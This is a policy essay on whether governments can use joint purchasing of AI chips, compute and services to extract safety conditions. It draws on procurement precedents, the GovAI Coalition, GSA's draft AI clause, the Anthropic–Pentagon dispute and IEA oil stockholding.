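A European government that wants a condition from the last two rows could get it in other ways. It could pass a law, but then it would no longer need the purchase. It could accept a voluntary promise from the supplier, provided that it did not score the promise when comparing bids. A group could also let members outside the European Union ask for the firm-wide terms, which would protect European citizens as well. But the European members would then be contributing their orders without asking for the most useful conditions.

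### Green buildings and sleeping computers

Lawful purchase conditions can still have little effect on suppliers. The European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that public purchasing aimed at social, environmental and innovation goals had a limited impact overall, and that most public buyers still chose on price alone. The best evidence that purchasing rules can spread beyond the government's own orders comes from the United States.

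In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied whether private developers built more green buildings in Californian cities that had ordered their own departments to build them. They measured this with LEED, a standard under which an outside body certifies buildings that earn enough points for features such as energy efficiency.

Simcoe and Toffel found that private developers adopted LEED more in cities with green building rules, although the rules did not apply to them. More local architects and engineers in those cities also obtained LEED accreditation. Cities that pass such rules also have many residents who like green buildings, so a simple comparison with other cities would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched each city that had a rule with similar cities that did not, and followed private construction over time. They also used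 the rules of neighbouring cities to separate the effect of a rule from the tastes of the city that passed it.

They concluded that the public orders helped solve a coordination problem. Architects didn't want to learn the standard without clients, and clients didn't want to ask for it without experienced architects. Government orders gave specialists a reason to train, and private clients could then hire them. Public contracts may have a similar effect on AI audits. Few organisations can test a frontier model or audit its developer, and a steady flow of contracts requiring such work would pay for more people to learn how. However, construction is a local business with many firms, and the same may not happen in an industry with a handful of developers.

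The computer case is more familiar but harder to interpret. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that dropped to 30 watts or less when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the standard. He noted that the federal government was the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. Agencies could make exceptions for cost, performance or lack of supply. By the end of the decade, most computers and nearly all monitors and printers sold in the United States met the standard.

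Manufacturers had good reason to make their whole range comply. Laptops already had the necessary technology, the feature added little to the cost of a desktop machine, and running separate production lines for the government would have cost more. Nobody can say how much of the change was due to Clinton's order. IBM, Apple and other large manufacturers had joined the programme before he signed it, and there was no similar country without such an order to compare with the United States.

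The order also changed the machines more than it changed electricity use. For a study published in 2006, Webber and colleagues visited American offices at night and found that most of the monitors left on had gone into low-power mode, but few of the computers had. The computers had the feature, but users or their IT departments had often not turned it on. Location checks that Nvidia shipped switched off would have the same weakness.

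### Affirmative action and what lasts after a contract

From 1965 until Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors to take active steps to employ minorities and, later, women. Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan with goals, and a federal office reviewed some of these plans. The duty covered a contractor's whole workforce, including people who never worked on a government contract, and it applied to employers of about a fifth of American workers.

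Jonathan Leonard (1984) compared more than 68,000 workplaces between 1974 and 1980 and found that Black employment grew faster at contractors than at other companies. Reviews by the federal office had a separate effect. Fidan Ana Kurtulus (2016) used three decades of employers' reports and found that the gains came mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the government enforced the order more vigorously. Both results suggest that the written duty had much less effect without inspectors.

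Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) examined what happens when a contract ends. Workplaces became federal contractors in different years, which let Miller compare each one's trend before and after. In the five years after a workplace first became a contractor, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at about the same pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor and no longer had any affirmative action duty. Miller argues that this is partly because employers had invested in better ways to judge applicants, which were still worth using.

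This is encouraging for a buyer group that might hold together for only a few years. A developer that has built a testing team and a reporting system to win a contract may keep them afterwards. But Miller's explanation depends on the new methods being useful to the employer. Outside audits that find embarrassing problems, or tests that delay a profitable release, may not be useful to a developer, which could drop them as soon as the contract ended.

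### Section 889

Congress set a stronger firm-wide condition against Chinese telecoms equipment in Section 889 of the defence authorisation act it passed in 2018. The section has barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua since August 2019. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from signing contracts with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of its systems, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. A contractor with Hikvision cameras in its car park therefore has to check whether the rule covers them.

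The government estimated that complying with the second rule would cost about $12 billion in its first year. Contractors accepted that cost because they wanted federal business and their competitors faced the same cost. Huawei sued, and in 2020 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case, reasoning that companies have no constitutional right to government contracts.

Section 889 shows that a government can lawfully attach a condition to everything a supplier does, if its legislature says so and national security is at stake. It is weaker evidence that such a condition works. American regulators were also telling telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment, and export controls were cutting Huawei off from American technology, so the purchasing rule's effect is hard to isolate. The checks are also light, because a contractor only has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own systems, which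 does not require an audit, and declare the result. The rule about a company's own use applies only to the main contractor, not to its subcontractors.

Still, the question contractors must answer under Section 889, whether they use equipment made by one of five named companies, is unusually simple. Whether they train AI models safely would be much harder to answer honestly, let alone to check. A condition modelled on Section 889 could bar suppliers that rent capacity from data centres without a recognised security certificate. That would extend a buyer's influence to companies it has no contract with, including chipmakers' largest customers, if their suppliers cared enough about government business.

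### What made these conditions work, and whether compute has it

The conditions that changed behaviour shared several features, though not every case had all of them. LEED and Energy Star were existing standards that buyers and suppliers could both use, and suppliers could meet them at modest cost. Someone could check compliance without relying on the supplier's word, by certifying a building or measuring a computer's power use. The government was also either the largest single customer, as with computers, or the source of contracts that many companies could not do without.

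Swedish regions ask their suppliers for human rights policies. But when Swedwatch investigated factories in Faisalabad and Karachi that make hospital textiles for the regions, workers reported poverty wages, unsafe conditions and harassment. Swedwatch also found that audits often missed these problems.

| Feature | AI chips | Compute time | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Emerging for location checks | Exists for security, not for customer screening | EU code of practice; American minimum standards due in January 2027 |
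| Government's importance to the seller | Low for Nvidia, higher for smaller designers | High at a publicly backed site, low elsewhere | Probably low for the largest developers |
| Cost to the seller | Low for location checks | Moderate, because screening may turn away tenants | Low for audits, high if tests delay a release |
| Ease of checking | Good | Fair | Poor without an outside evaluator |

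Cost is the strongest point for compute purchasing as a lever, and the size of the public customer is the weakest. Computer makers in 1993 could not easily replace the federal government as a customer, whereas Nvidia has other customers waiting to take the place of any buyer group. Chip orders alone are therefore unlikely to produce an AI version of Energy Star. A publicly backed data centre has more of the necessary features, and a government could make up for some of the missing ones by asking for a standard that developers have already accepted.

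It also helps if the standard exists before governments require it. LEED and Energy Star did, so public buyers only had to name them. If each member of a buyer group wrote its own AI safety test, suppliers would face several sets of costs, and private customers would have no single test to copy.

### Conditions that governments wrote and then weakened

Governments, like suppliers, may abandon purchase conditions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. Under Biden, the department wanted large recipients to provide childcare for workers, share unexpectedly high profits with the government and limit buybacks of their own shares. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* argues that many of these conditions were not legally binding and that the government rolled them back during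 implementation.

The act's condition on share buybacks was too narrow from the start. It barred companies from spending the subsidy itself on buybacks, but a company could use the subsidy for its factory and its own money to buy back shares. AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, gives the example of BAE Systems, a defence company that received one of the first awards, worth $35 million, in the middle of a share repurchase programme worth billions. The department could only encourage recipients not to buy back shares. Under a compute contract, a developer could similarly follow safety rules on publicly funded machines and move its riskier work to other machines.

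AI Now Institute proposes binding conditions with automatic clawbacks, which make the recipient return money in proportion to each breach. The government would check compliance against independent data, such as wage records or audited electricity bills, rather than the company's own declaration. The institute bases this on a rule that lets the Commerce Department recover up to the full award if a recipient engages in joint research or technology licensing with certain foreign organisations. This would work for compute conditions that can be checked against independent records, such as a site's electricity use, but less well for conditions on a model's safety.

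A government can also waive its own clawbacks. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of Intel's unpaid subsidies into a stake of about 10% in the company. As part of the deal, it gave up binding clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to require enforcement, which would bind officials but not a later Congress. A buyer group could protect its conditions by requiring every member's consent to waive one. A new government in one country could then leave the group but could not release the supplier on its own.

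The CHIPS Act is an imperfect guide to purchasing because it provided subsidies. A subsidy supports something the recipient wants to do, while a purchase gets the government a product or service it will use. Under the European directive, merely financing an activity, especially through grants, does not usually count as procurement. A government that gives a grant therefore doesn't have to link its conditions to the subject matter of a contract and can ask for firm-wide safety measures more freely, although it must follow the rules on state aid. It also has less control after paying than a buyer who pays monthly, because it must recover money that the company may have spent.

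European purchasers would also find it harder to drop a condition later than the Commerce Department did. Under the 2014 directive, a buyer generally has to hold a new tender if it changes a contract so much that other companies might have bid or won under the new terms. A company that didn't bid because of a costly safety condition could sue if the government later waived it for the winner. The proposed regulation may weaken this protection, because changes worth up to 15% of the contract's original value would count as minor, according to Loyens & Loeff. Many safety conditions cost far less than that, so a buyer group would be wise to state in the original tender that its safety terms are essential to the contract.

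## How United States governments have used AI purchasing

American governments have used AI contracts both to add safeguards and to remove them. Cities and California have asked vendors to explain how their systems work and what protections they include. In 2026 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, asked vendors to give up limits the vendors had set. In each case, the government was buying AI services, not chips or compute time.

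### Cities that agreed on a common form

The closest American equivalent to a buyer group began in San José, California. Vendors hesitated to answer when the city asked about privacy and data use in their products, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other agencies had the same complaint, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023. The GovAI Coalition published its first documents in March 2024. By then it had more than 150 local, county and state agencies, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024) co-written by a San José employee.

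The commentary identifies two of those documents as critical for purchasing: standard clauses for AI contracts and the AI FactSheet. The FactSheet is a reporting condition, a form on which the vendor gives details such as the system's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. The agencies don't pool their budgets. Each signs its own contracts, and the coalition supplies the wording.

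Sharing a common form makes sense because a vendor does about the same amount of work to complete it no matter how many cities ask. It also helps towns without a lawyer who knows about AI.

By April 2026 the GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). San José's council had just voted unanimously to make it an independent non-profit. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the change, Macasero reported in The Mercury News, and the new body will have a committee on procurement.

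Those numbers show that agencies want the templates, but there is little public evidence that vendors have changed their terms because of them. The templates are voluntary, so a member can adopt the FactSheet and still buy from a company that leaves it blank. Like the drugstore chains in the antibiotics study, the GovAI Coalition is large but has no list of approved products. It could publish the names of vendors that have completed the FactSheet, and members could agree to buy only from them.

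### California's certifications

Executive Order N-5-26, which Governor Newsom signed on March 30, 2026, gave state agencies until July 28 to recommend certifications for AI vendors. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents the order as a response to the federal government's removal of protections, but it promises only to "explore" stronger standards.

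Lawyers who advise vendors read California's Executive Order N-5-26 as fairly mild. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), the state may build the certifications into its contracting but does not have to. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The order does, however, apply to vendors anywhere in the country that want state business.

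Two less noticed parts of the order may matter more. The order calls for changes to the state's contractor responsibility rules, which help decide whether a company is fit to hold a state contract, so a company that failed could lose more than one sale. The order also tells the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain-risk designations and issue guidance for state buyers, according to *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*. California could then keep buying from a company that the federal government had blacklisted. This would strengthen the company's bargaining position if a federal department threatened it, because it could still sell to the state.

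### The federal clause on "any lawful Government purpose"

GSA posted a draft AI clause on March 6, 2026, as part of an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing set of contracts for commercial products. Contracting officers would have had to insert it in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities, according to GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

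The law firm Baker Botts said one effect of the draft would be to override vendors' safety policies. Each contractor would grant the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would prevail over any conflicting commercial terms. Those terms include usage policies, so a developer that forbade some lawful use of its model could not have held a federal customer to that rule.

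GSA said its aim was to safeguard government data. That explains much of the clause but not the licence, since an agency can protect its data without a right to use the model for everything. The licence makes more sense as protection against losing a service, because an agency that has built its work around a model doesn't want the vendor to forbid part of that work later.

The draft would also have been hard for small contractors to comply with. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model met every provision, although it uses the model under a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate. Flow-down clauses work badly when the contractor is one of a frontier developer's smallest customers. A GovAI city that buys through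 a reseller would have the same problem if it set a safety condition.

On June 17 GSA published a second draft, which it said responded to comments on the first. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this draft pulls back from the sweeping licence. It protects vendors' trade secrets and requires GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause. It also replaces a ban on all foreign AI components with a preference for models from companies incorporated in the United States. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new version would still impose substantial obligations on contractors that process government data.

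GSA held a listening session in July, and contractors were still sending comments in August. One comment came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association whose members make a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts. Sellers can also coordinate through public comment on procurement rules, so a buyer group that consulted openly on its safety terms should expect a similar organised response.

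### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Most of what follows comes from the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for it.

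In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

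Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The dispute was therefore about who had the right to set the limits, and neither side expected Anthropic to police them.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors and would give none of them a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and said he would otherwise either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

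The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
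|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| While the case was pending | Judge blocked the designation, March 26 | Court left the designation in force, April 8 |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon had dropped its main allegation, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in use. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company that they were "very close". She called the ban on contractors' unrelated business a "secondary boycott" and ruled that it went beyond what the statute allowed. Section 889 also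 restricts contractors' unrelated business, but Congress wrote that restriction into the law.

The D.C. Circuit used a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

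On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes a rehearing as likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

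Both courts left the government's ordinary power as a customer intact. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another one. The same freedom would let a government refuse to buy from a developer because it rejected a safety test.

The penalty went well beyond the lost sale. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic still refused the term, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported on September 11, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the switch was nearly complete. It had taken about seven months, even though the department treated it as urgent and could choose among several strong models. A buyer group that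 threatened to drop a developer over safety would need to be ready for a similar wait.

### A buyer group with or without Washington

If the US government joined a group of middle powers, it would add perhaps $5–20 billion a year in purchases. But it has recently used its contracts to remove vendors' limits on how their AI is used, and the group can't ask a developer to forbid certain military uses while its largest member demands that the developer allow every lawful use.

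Other conditions would be easier for governments to agree on. The Trump administration has promoted outside audits and government review of new models before release, so a group that included Washington could plausibly ask for those, along with security standards and incident reports. The group would have to let each member set its own limits on government use of the models. That might be acceptable to a group mainly worried about dangerous capabilities or stolen models, but a group worried about surveillance would be giving up its main goal.

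It also isn't clear which American government the group would be dealing with. GSA changed its main demand in just over three months. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is divided over Anthropic, and Lin's ruling records that officials were talking with Anthropic about using its Mythos model for sensitive work while they defended the blacklist in court. The group might do better to invite particular buyers, such as GSA or California. But a state would be a less secure member than it looks, because federal policy can override its purchasing terms, as the Supreme Court's decision on Massachusetts and Burma shows.

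A purchasing group that excluded the United States could set stricter terms, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make American developers wary of accepting them. Suppose the group required a developer to train every model to refuse certain military tasks. If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon could argue that the developer had manipulated the product to deny its function, and good motives would be no defence. The developer's easiest solution would be a separate version for the US military, which Anthropic already had in Claude Gov. Firm-wide conditions on testing and disclosure carry less of this risk because they don't change what the model will do.

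Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not have taken this shape in Europe. Part of it is hard to imagine under European procurement law, because a demand that contractors stop dealing with a supplier in their unrelated business would lack the required link to the subject matter of their contracts.

### Should the buyer or the vendor set the limits?

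One argument for trusting elected buyers is that voters can remove a government but have no say over a developer's usage policy, which the company can rewrite whenever its owners or interests change. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Soldiers also need to know their tools will work. Under Secretary Emil Michael said he began to doubt this when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood the episode. If a company may refuse a lawful use it considers unwise, another may refuse a safety condition on the same grounds.

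On the other side, "lawful" often means whatever the executive's own lawyers think the law allows, long before a court or legislature considers the question. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, pointed to the amount of data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. Developers also know things about their models that buyers don't, including where they fail. And a vendor's refusal does little to prevent a use when the customer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, which often disagree about regulation, joined the same brief for Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities.

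The vendors' case is strongest on reliability. If a developer's tests show that its model can't safely control a weapon, a purchase contract should not require the developer to pretend otherwise. Their case is weaker on surveillance, where the disagreement is about what a government should be allowed to do. A legislature should settle that. In the meantime, a vendor's ban gives citizens some protection, but only until the government finds another vendor.

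A buyer group can respect both arguments by treating its conditions as a minimum. It can require tests, audits and incident reports, and leave each developer free to sell under stricter limits. Members that need a use the developer forbids can buy it elsewhere. Members should also agree not to punish a refusal beyond the contract in question. Developers that expect such punishment have good reason to avoid public tenders, and those that set the most limits would probably leave first.

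## What oil stockholding by the International Energy Agency shows

Governments that buy compute together would have to keep cooperating during shortages, when each member is tempted to look after itself. Oil importers faced that problem in 1973 and 1974, when Arab producers cut output and embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. In November 1974, sixteen importers founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now has 32 members. Members promise to hold emergency stocks of oil and to share supplies in a crisis. The IEA's history shows how well governments keep a shared promise that costs them money, but it can't show whether joint buying wins better terms, because the IEA doesn't buy oil or bargain with producers.

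### How the 90-day rule works

The founding treaty, which appears in a Latvian legal database as Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, first required each member to hold enough oil to last 60 days without net imports (imports minus exports). In November 1976 the members raised this to 90 days, according to the IEA. Oil in refinery tanks, large terminals and ships in port counts towards the total. Oil in pipelines, petrol stations and military stores does not. Members also subtract 10% for oil that nobody could extract even in an emergency, so the calculation is

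days of cover = 0.9 × stocks ÷ average daily net imports in the previous year

Australia had 50 days of cover at the end of 2025, according to Argus Media. Assuming net imports of roughly 1 million barrels a day, its stocks were 50 × 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 million barrels, and it would need 100 million to reach 90 days. At $80 a barrel, buying the other 44 million would cost about $3.5 billion, not counting storage tanks.

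Cover can also fall while stocks stay the same. If Australia's own production dropped by 100,000 barrels a day and imports made up the difference, 50 days of cover would become about 45. Mark the Graph (2026), a personal blog, attributes Australia's shortfall mainly to declining output from the Bass Strait oilfields and growing imports, while the amount of oil stored onshore changed little.

A member can also meet its obligation with spare production capacity, or with stocks held in another country whose government has promised not to block their export. Net exporters have no obligation to hold stocks. The United States is now a net exporter, so it keeps the group's largest reserve by choice.

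### What the treaty provides for in a shortage

If IEA members together lose oil supplies equal to 7% of their normal consumption, each has to cut its use by 7% and they share the available oil. At 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. If one member alone loses more than 7%, it absorbs the first 7% and the others make up the rest, which protects a country that producers have singled out.

The sharing formula gives each member a "supply right":

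supply right = permitted consumption − the member's share of the drawdown from stocks

Suppose a member normally uses 1 million barrels a day. After a 7% cut, it may use 930,000. If its share of the drawdown is 100,000, its supply right is 830,000. If it can produce and import only 700,000, the other members must supply the remaining 130,000. The formula bases the drawdown on the stocks a member is supposed to hold, regardless of what it actually holds. A member with empty tanks would still have a right to only 830,000 barrels and would have to do without the other 100,000.

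The IEA's voting rules make emergency action the default. Once its staff find that a shortage has reached a trigger, committees of member governments have about eight days to review the finding. The emergency measures then go ahead unless a special majority votes to stop them. Stopping them in a shortage across the group takes 23 of the 30 members listed in the 2022 version of the treaty, with at least 60% of the weighted votes. Each member has three votes plus extra votes for its oil consumption, so the United States has 45 of the 190 and Luxembourg has 3. The other members could pass an ordinary decision even if the United States, Japan and Germany all voted against it.

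However, the treaty requires unanimity for new obligations and for emergency measures it doesn't already provide for. The members have never used the compulsory sharing system in a crisis. All six of their joint actions have been agreed releases of stocks, and the 2026 decision was unanimous, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

Between crises, a standing group of officials reviews each member's stocks and its plans for reducing demand. Teams that include officials from other members visit each country every few years. The governing board can recommend improvements by majority vote, but its recommendations are not binding.

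### Six releases and their effect on prices

The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists the crises that led to the releases. The estimates below for 1991, 2005 and 2011 come from *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* (Kilian and Zhou, 2019) and cover only the American part of each release.

| Year | Crisis | Joint release | Effect on prices |
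|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | Plan for up to 2.5 million barrels a day | $2 a barrel lower after seven months |
| 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels | $3 a barrel lower after three months |
| 2011 | Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels | Up to $12 a barrel lower after four months |
| 2022 (two releases) | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 183 million barrels | American petrol 17 to 42 cents a gallon cheaper |
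| 2026 | Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | More than 400 million barrels | No comparable estimate |

Kilian and Zhou, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, built a model from monthly data on oil production, stocks, prices and world economic activity between 1977 and 2018, and used it to estimate what prices would have been without the releases. The estimated effects on prices were modest, even for the releases of 1991 and 2005, which policymakers remember as great successes. Private companies tended to add to their stocks when the government reduced its reserve, which offset part of the effect in the short run.

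The 2022 estimate comes from *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* by Harris and Wolfram (2022), two US Treasury officials who were assessing their own administration's policy. They assessed 240 million barrels, more than the joint release, because the United States also sold oil on its own. Their range is equivalent to about $7 to $18 a barrel. It assumes that oil producers didn't respond to the lower price and that petrol stations passed on the whole saving, and both assumptions make the effect look larger.

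In 2026 the members pledged 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan (IEA, 2026). The release was small compared with the shortage. *Implications of the Iran war for U.S. inflation* (Kilian, Plante and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortfall of 15% of world supply, or about 15 million barrels a day, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected the release to add about 3.3 million a day. The release was also slow, with about 164 million barrels released by mid-May, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*, and about 330 million by mid-October.

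The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said the release had calmed markets, but ARY News' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* reports that the benchmark Brent price was then about $10 higher than at the announcement. Prices might have risen further without the release, so the increase doesn't show that it failed.

The United States lent its oil to companies, which are due to return about 200 million barrels by 2028, according to *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026). Kilian and Zhou found that such loans eventually raise the oil price, so later buyers may pay for part of the price relief in 2026.

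A reserve also needs upkeep. Argus Media reports that the 2022 US drawdown led to repairs costing tens of millions of dollars. In *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*, Occhino (2026) reports a federal watchdog's warning that the US reserve is ageing and shrinking and has no target size.

### What falling short cost Australia

Australia has been below the 90-day stockholding requirement since 2012 and is the only member that doesn't meet it, according to the broadcaster SBS. In 2018 its energy minister ordered a review to help plan how to comply again by 2026, The New Daily (2019) reported. By 2026, the government no longer planned to meet the standard. It relies instead on a national rule that makes fuel companies hold minimum stocks.

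The treaty sets no fine for falling short, and Australia has kept its vote. It also contributed 4.8 million barrels from industry stocks to the 2026 release, which would have lowered its cover by about four days on the round figures above.

This has left Australia more exposed to a crisis and eventually brought political pressure at home. In April 2026, the opposition promised A$800 million to double the companies' minimum stocks and add a billion litres of storage. Ostwald (2026), in *2 Fifths of FA*, calculates from government data that the money would pay for only about a fifth of the storage the promise requires. A billion litres is about 6.3 million barrels, or less than six days of cover using the same round figures.

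Australia's case is mildly encouraging for a group that buys compute together. The other members kept their stocks through the fourteen years in which Australia, a small country, fell short. But each member's stocks also protect that member. A government that accepts a higher price in return for a safety audit gets much less benefit for itself, so it would be more tempted to leave the cost to others.

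### Where compute differs from oil

A government can store oil in an underground cavern for decades and sell it later, sometimes at a profit. An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones arrive. The loss is slower in a shortage, as the rise in rental prices for old Nvidia chips in early 2026 suggests, but stockpiling unused chips would still be a poor investment.

Oil is also easier to swap than chips. A country can lend a barrel today and accept a similar one in two years, as the United States is doing, whereas software written for Nvidia's chips often needs reworking to run on AMD's. Even oil is not perfectly interchangeable. In October 2026 the IEA gave priority to releasing diesel because it was especially scarce, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). Governments could lend one another compute time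 more easily than chips if the borrower could legally send its data abroad.

Oil that a government already has in its tanks is safe from a producer's embargo. Rented compute is less secure, because a cloud company or AI developer can suspend a government's account within minutes. Owning the machines mostly solves this problem, though the machines still need software updates and spare parts.

Oil and chip shortages also have different causes. War or a hurricane interrupts the flow of oil, and a reserve can cover part of the gap until the flow resumes. Chips are scarce in 2026 because demand is growing faster than factories can expand, and no stockpile could cover that gap for long. Wood Mackenzie similarly calls strategic oil stocks a "one-off intervention" that cannot cover a sustained gap in supply.

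The biggest difference is in what members ask of sellers. The treaty commits members to "co-operative relations" with oil-producing countries and to a price for shared oil based on ordinary commercial deals. Members also state in it that they don't aim to increase their share of world supply in an emergency. Nothing in the treaty makes their purchases depend on how producers drill, treat workers or control pollution. The IEA is therefore not a precedent for winning safety conditions, however well it coordinates reserves.

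### What a buyer group could copy

The IEA's rules are more useful as a model for keeping a group together. A compute group could give each member an equally measurable duty, such as placing 80% of its public spending on AI services and rented compute under the common safety terms. Because the duty would depend only on the government's own spending, growth in private demand for compute would not put the government in breach, which would avoid Australia's problem.

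A small secretariat could collect members' contracts, suppliers' audit reports and operators' usage records. Oil companies give the IEA confidential data, and AI companies might rather send the secretariat one report than answer twenty ministries. If members regularly reviewed one another's contracts, they would also find it harder to quietly waive a condition in return for earlier delivery.

The most valuable rule to copy is probably the one that makes action the default. If the secretariat found that an AI developer had released a model without the required tests, all members would suspend new orders after eight days unless a special majority voted against it. The developer could not block the suspension by persuading one friendly government to veto it. Eight days may be too short, though, because European members would still have to give the company a chance to respond before excluding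 it from a tender.

Members could also adopt the treaty's protection for a single country that loses its supply. If a cloud company cut off one government for enforcing the safety terms, the others would lend it compute time in proportion to their own use. This would make retaliation less effective, and compute can be lent faster than oil can be shipped. To discourage free riding, the group could calculate a member's share of the help as if it had met its own duty, as the oil formula does.

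Two less prominent IEA provisions would make it easier to include the United States. Article 65 lets some members run a joint project without binding the rest. A similar rule in a compute group would let the United States take part in audits and stay out of any terms on military use. IEA members must also give twelve months' notice before leaving, and the same requirement would keep a new government from abandoning a compute contract as soon as it took office.

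### What a reserve of compute would be

A compute reserve would be closer to the spare production capacity in the treaty than to a tank of oil, because a chip keeps producing computing time for as long as it works. An oil reserve for 180 days costs twice as much as one for 90, while a compute reserve costs about the same to build whether the interruption lasts a month or a year. Governments should therefore measure a compute reserve by the share of essential work it can run rather than by days of cover.

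Suppose a government rents 10,000 accelerators and uses a third of them for work it can't interrupt, such as processing hospital records. It would need about 3,300 chips in reserve. At $50,000 each, they would cost $165 million, or $33 million a year over five years, plus electricity and staff. Britain's Isambard-AI already has more chips than that, though many are in use for research.

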